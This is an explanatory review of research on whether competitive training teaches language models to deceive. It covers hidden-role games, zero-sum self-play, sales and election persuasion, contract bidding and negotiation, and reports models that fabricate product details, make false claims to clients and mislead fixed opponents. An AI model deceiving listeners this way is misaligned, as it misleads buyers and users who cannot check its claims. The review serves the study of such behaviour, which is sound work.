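The hidden players gained 22.5 percentage points against Gemma but nothing against the new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B. Each figure comes from 360 games, so chance could have hidden a gain of a few points against Qwen but is unlikely to have hidden one of 22.5. Improvement against Qwen was also possible, since imitation had already raised the hidden players' win rate against it from 26.7 to 37.5 percent.

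In the opposed version of the prize game, a sender who always lies gains against a listener who follows most messages but only breaks even against one who follows half of them. A learning listener would stop following such a sender, which would remove the reward for lying. Gemma's weights never changed, so anything that fooled it once would keep working throughout training.

The villagers' gains did carry over to the new opponent, probably because villagers mainly need to persuade other villagers. The trained model played a whole team in the tests, so those other villagers were copies of the same model whatever the opponent was. Werewolves, however, needed votes from villagers played by the opponent. He and colleagues suggest training against more varied opponents, which might teach deception that works more widely.

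The hidden side won 38 fewer games in total at 240 updates than at 180 because the model had become worse at two games outside training. Spies in a game called Resistance won 25 fewer, largely because they often stopped sabotaging missions. Chameleons won 18 fewer, in many cases because they could no longer name the secret word when caught. The model's framing had little to do with the decline. Gemma couldn't learn, so the decline isn't a sign that it had stopped believing the model.

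Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, found a similar weakness in training against one opponent. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5 percent, but its average score on tests of mathematics and general reasoning fell slightly, from 34.0 to 33.4 percent. A model that learned Kuhn poker by self-play averaged 43.4 percent on the same tests.

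Self-play lets the listener adapt, but it isn't a reliable remedy. When He et al. had one model control both teams, the model collapsed after about 90 updates and generated text until it hit the length limit.

### Can players talk in two-player self-play?

SPIRAL trains models on three two-player games with zero-sum rewards. In two of them, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, players can't send messages. Tic-tac-toe also has no hidden information, and in Kuhn poker a player can mislead the opponent only by betting or passing.

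The third game, Simple Negotiation, is less clear. Each player holds resources such as wheat and wood, and the two players value them differently, so a trade can benefit both. The training reward is still zero-sum, because one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. Players make proposals and counteroffers, and Liu and colleagues say that success requires "communicating strategically", but they don't specify in their description of the rules whether players can add free messages to their offers.

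Liu and colleagues did not measure bluffing or lying in any of these games, but they did test their models on Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to talk the other into choosing a wrong one. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original model won 49.6 percent of the time and the version trained on all three games won 84.0 percent.

This may not be evidence that zero-sum training teaches deception. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe had a win rate of 79.9 percent, and it could hardly have learned to mislead anyone from a game with no hidden information or communication. The untrained model also did very badly at most games, so much of the improvement may come from following rules and reasoning more carefully. The win rates don't distinguish between misleading an opponent and guessing.

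Theory predicts that talk alone gives no lasting advantage to either of two players with opposed interests. SPIRAL neither confirms nor contradicts this, since players could not lie with words in at least two of its three training games.

### Rivals who need an audience

Sellers, political candidates and companies bidding for work also have opponents, but they need to persuade someone else. If a customer will buy from one of two sellers, the sellers' interests are strictly opposed. Each seller's relationship with the customer is mixed, because the seller and the customer both gain from a sale that suits the customer, but the seller also gains from one that doesn't. The customer therefore has reason to listen to the seller but also to doubt what they say, like the firm deciding whether to give Sally a demanding job.

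El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete in three such settings. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each source, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who saw only the messages and chose the one they preferred. Training then made the model more likely to write the message that the majority chose.

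A second training method also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. The next table gives its results. GPT-4o compared each message with its source to look for false content, and the last column shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's:

| Setting and model | False content before training | False content after training | Contests won |
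|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Most of these increases started from a low level. False content in Qwen's sales pitches, for example, rose from about 9 to about 13 out of 1,024, and the model hardly won any more contests. In the sixth case, Llama's posts became more accurate and won more often.

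El and Zou's abstract makes success and deception look more closely linked than they were. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The version of Llama that produced the sales increase misrepresented products only 5.7 percent more often than before.

With a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar facts, the average gain in contests won was larger. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent, but election disinformation didn't change. The effect of competition on truthfulness therefore seems to depend on the audience.

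GPT-4o's check also can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. In one example, a trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In another, a model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Training may have taught the models to add specific details because the audience liked them, whether or not they were true. The false claims can still mislead a buyer, but the silicone claim is little evidence that the model believed the case was made of something else.

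This training didn't penalize fabrication, because the audience never saw the source or received the product and so could not learn that a claim was false. El and Zou point out that real users might catch fabrications and penalize them. Still, people didn't reject the trained model's style. When El and Zou showed human judges pairs of sales pitches by Llama, the judges preferred the trained version in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons.

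### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also learn from competition without changing its weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had language models bid against each other for work in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. An honest bidder would have to admit that it would miss either the deadline or the budget.

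GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, who compared each statement with the bidder's true costs and abilities. After a session, a bidder learned the result, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its own instructions once. The table averages the results for six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the prompt neither allowed nor forbade deception:

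| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |

The models were already deceiving the client in most sessions, so competition didn't create the behavior. Deception rose much less than wins did, and the win rates are hard to interpret. The "before" column repeats the results of a version in which each bidder made only one statement. In that version, the two bidders' reported win rates add up to at most 12 percent, although the client was told to name a winner. In a version with several rounds of debate, they always add up to 100 percent. Some of the increase in wins could therefore come from a change in format or scoring rather than from more persuasive lies.

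Ying and colleagues also tried giving the bidders advice before they rewrote their instructions. One version warned them not to lie because being caught would ruin their reputation. In a smaller test of this version with ten scenarios, Gemini won every contract, but Gemini and Kimi K2 each made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But they define the measure as the number of distinct deceptive claims, so the advice seems to have failed. The models also had no reason to take the warning seriously, since the client never found out the truth.

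When advised to deceive, Gemini and Qwen each developed a strategy in one scenario that won every contract in nine others. With the honest advice, Qwen won 67 percent. He and colleagues found that learned deception didn't carry over, but they changed the listener, whereas Ying and colleagues changed the job and kept the same client model. A strategy that works on GPT-4o as a website client may well work on it as a catering client.

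### Rewards for changing a listener's mind

A reward for winning comes only at the end of a game, so it is hard to tell which messages helped. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a more direct reward for crewmates in a text version of Among Us. They asked every crewmate whom it would vote for before the discussion and after each message, and rewarded a crewmate when its message increased the others' suspicion of the true impostor. The crewmates also practiced predicting the impostor from the discussion, so that they learned to listen as well as speak.

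The two teams have opposite goals, but this reward applies only to talk between teammates, who share a goal. Crewmates learned to accuse suspects and offer evidence, and they won about twice as often as with standard reinforcement learning. Sarkar and colleagues focused on the crewmates, so these gains don't show whether training makes impostors lie more.

The reward favors true conclusions, even if false statements lead to them. A crewmate who correctly suspects Green could invent an eyewitness account and still earn the reward if the others became more certain of Green's guilt. An honest account is safer when the speaker isn't sure, because a false one could turn the others against an innocent player.

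By contrast, the speech training by Zhang and colleagues, which raised win rates for both sides in Werewolf, rewards speeches regardless of whether they are true. Before each speech, the model lists three desirable replies from the next player and three undesirable ones. The reward is higher if the speech makes the desirable replies more likely and the undesirable ones less likely.

Persuasive training doesn't always help the deceiving side most. In Avalon, a hidden-role game, it raised the evil side's win rate from 16.0 to 30.9 percent and the good side's only from 70.5 to 73.1 percent. But in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, another hidden-role game, the villagers' win rate rose from 56.1 to 61.7 percent, while the werewolves' stayed at about 40 percent.

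### Has anyone varied only the conflict of interest?

None of these studies measures how lying changes when only the degree of conflict between the players' interests changes. They also differ in their games, models, rewards, listeners and definitions of deception, so comparing their results can't show whether models learn to lie more under full or partial conflict.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, come closest. They trained GPT-3.5 on a game in which two players talk and then divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. If a deal gives one player items worth *X* and the other items worth *Y*, the first player's reward is

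*X* + *λY*,

and the second player's is *Y* + *λX*. The number *λ* sets how much each player cares about the other's result. For a deal worth 7 to one player and 5 to the other, the rewards are 12 each when *λ* = 1, 7 and 5 when *λ* = 0, and 2 and −2 when *λ* = −1. If the players fail to agree, both get 0.

In each round of training, copies of the model played 500 games, and the next version learned from the dialogues with above-average rewards. Average rewards in self-play rose from 0.7 to 12.1 when the players fully shared interests and from 0.4 to 5.8 when each player cared only about its own items. Dialogues became much longer when interests were shared and shorter when each player cared only about its own items. The shorter dialogues could mean that players with conflicting interests had less to tell each other, or just that they communicated more efficiently.

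With *λ* = −1, the model didn't improve against an outside opponent, GPT-4, and it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. Some of those failures may have been good play, because unless a deal is exactly even, one player gets less than 0 from it and would do better to refuse.

Liao and colleagues also changed the training method for this version. Few games produced a positive reward, so they kept some zero-reward games in which the players had reached an agreement. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict of interest. The main results also concern rewards and agreements rather than lies. But experimenters could measure lying in the same game, because they know each player's private values and could check what the players say about them at every setting of *λ*.
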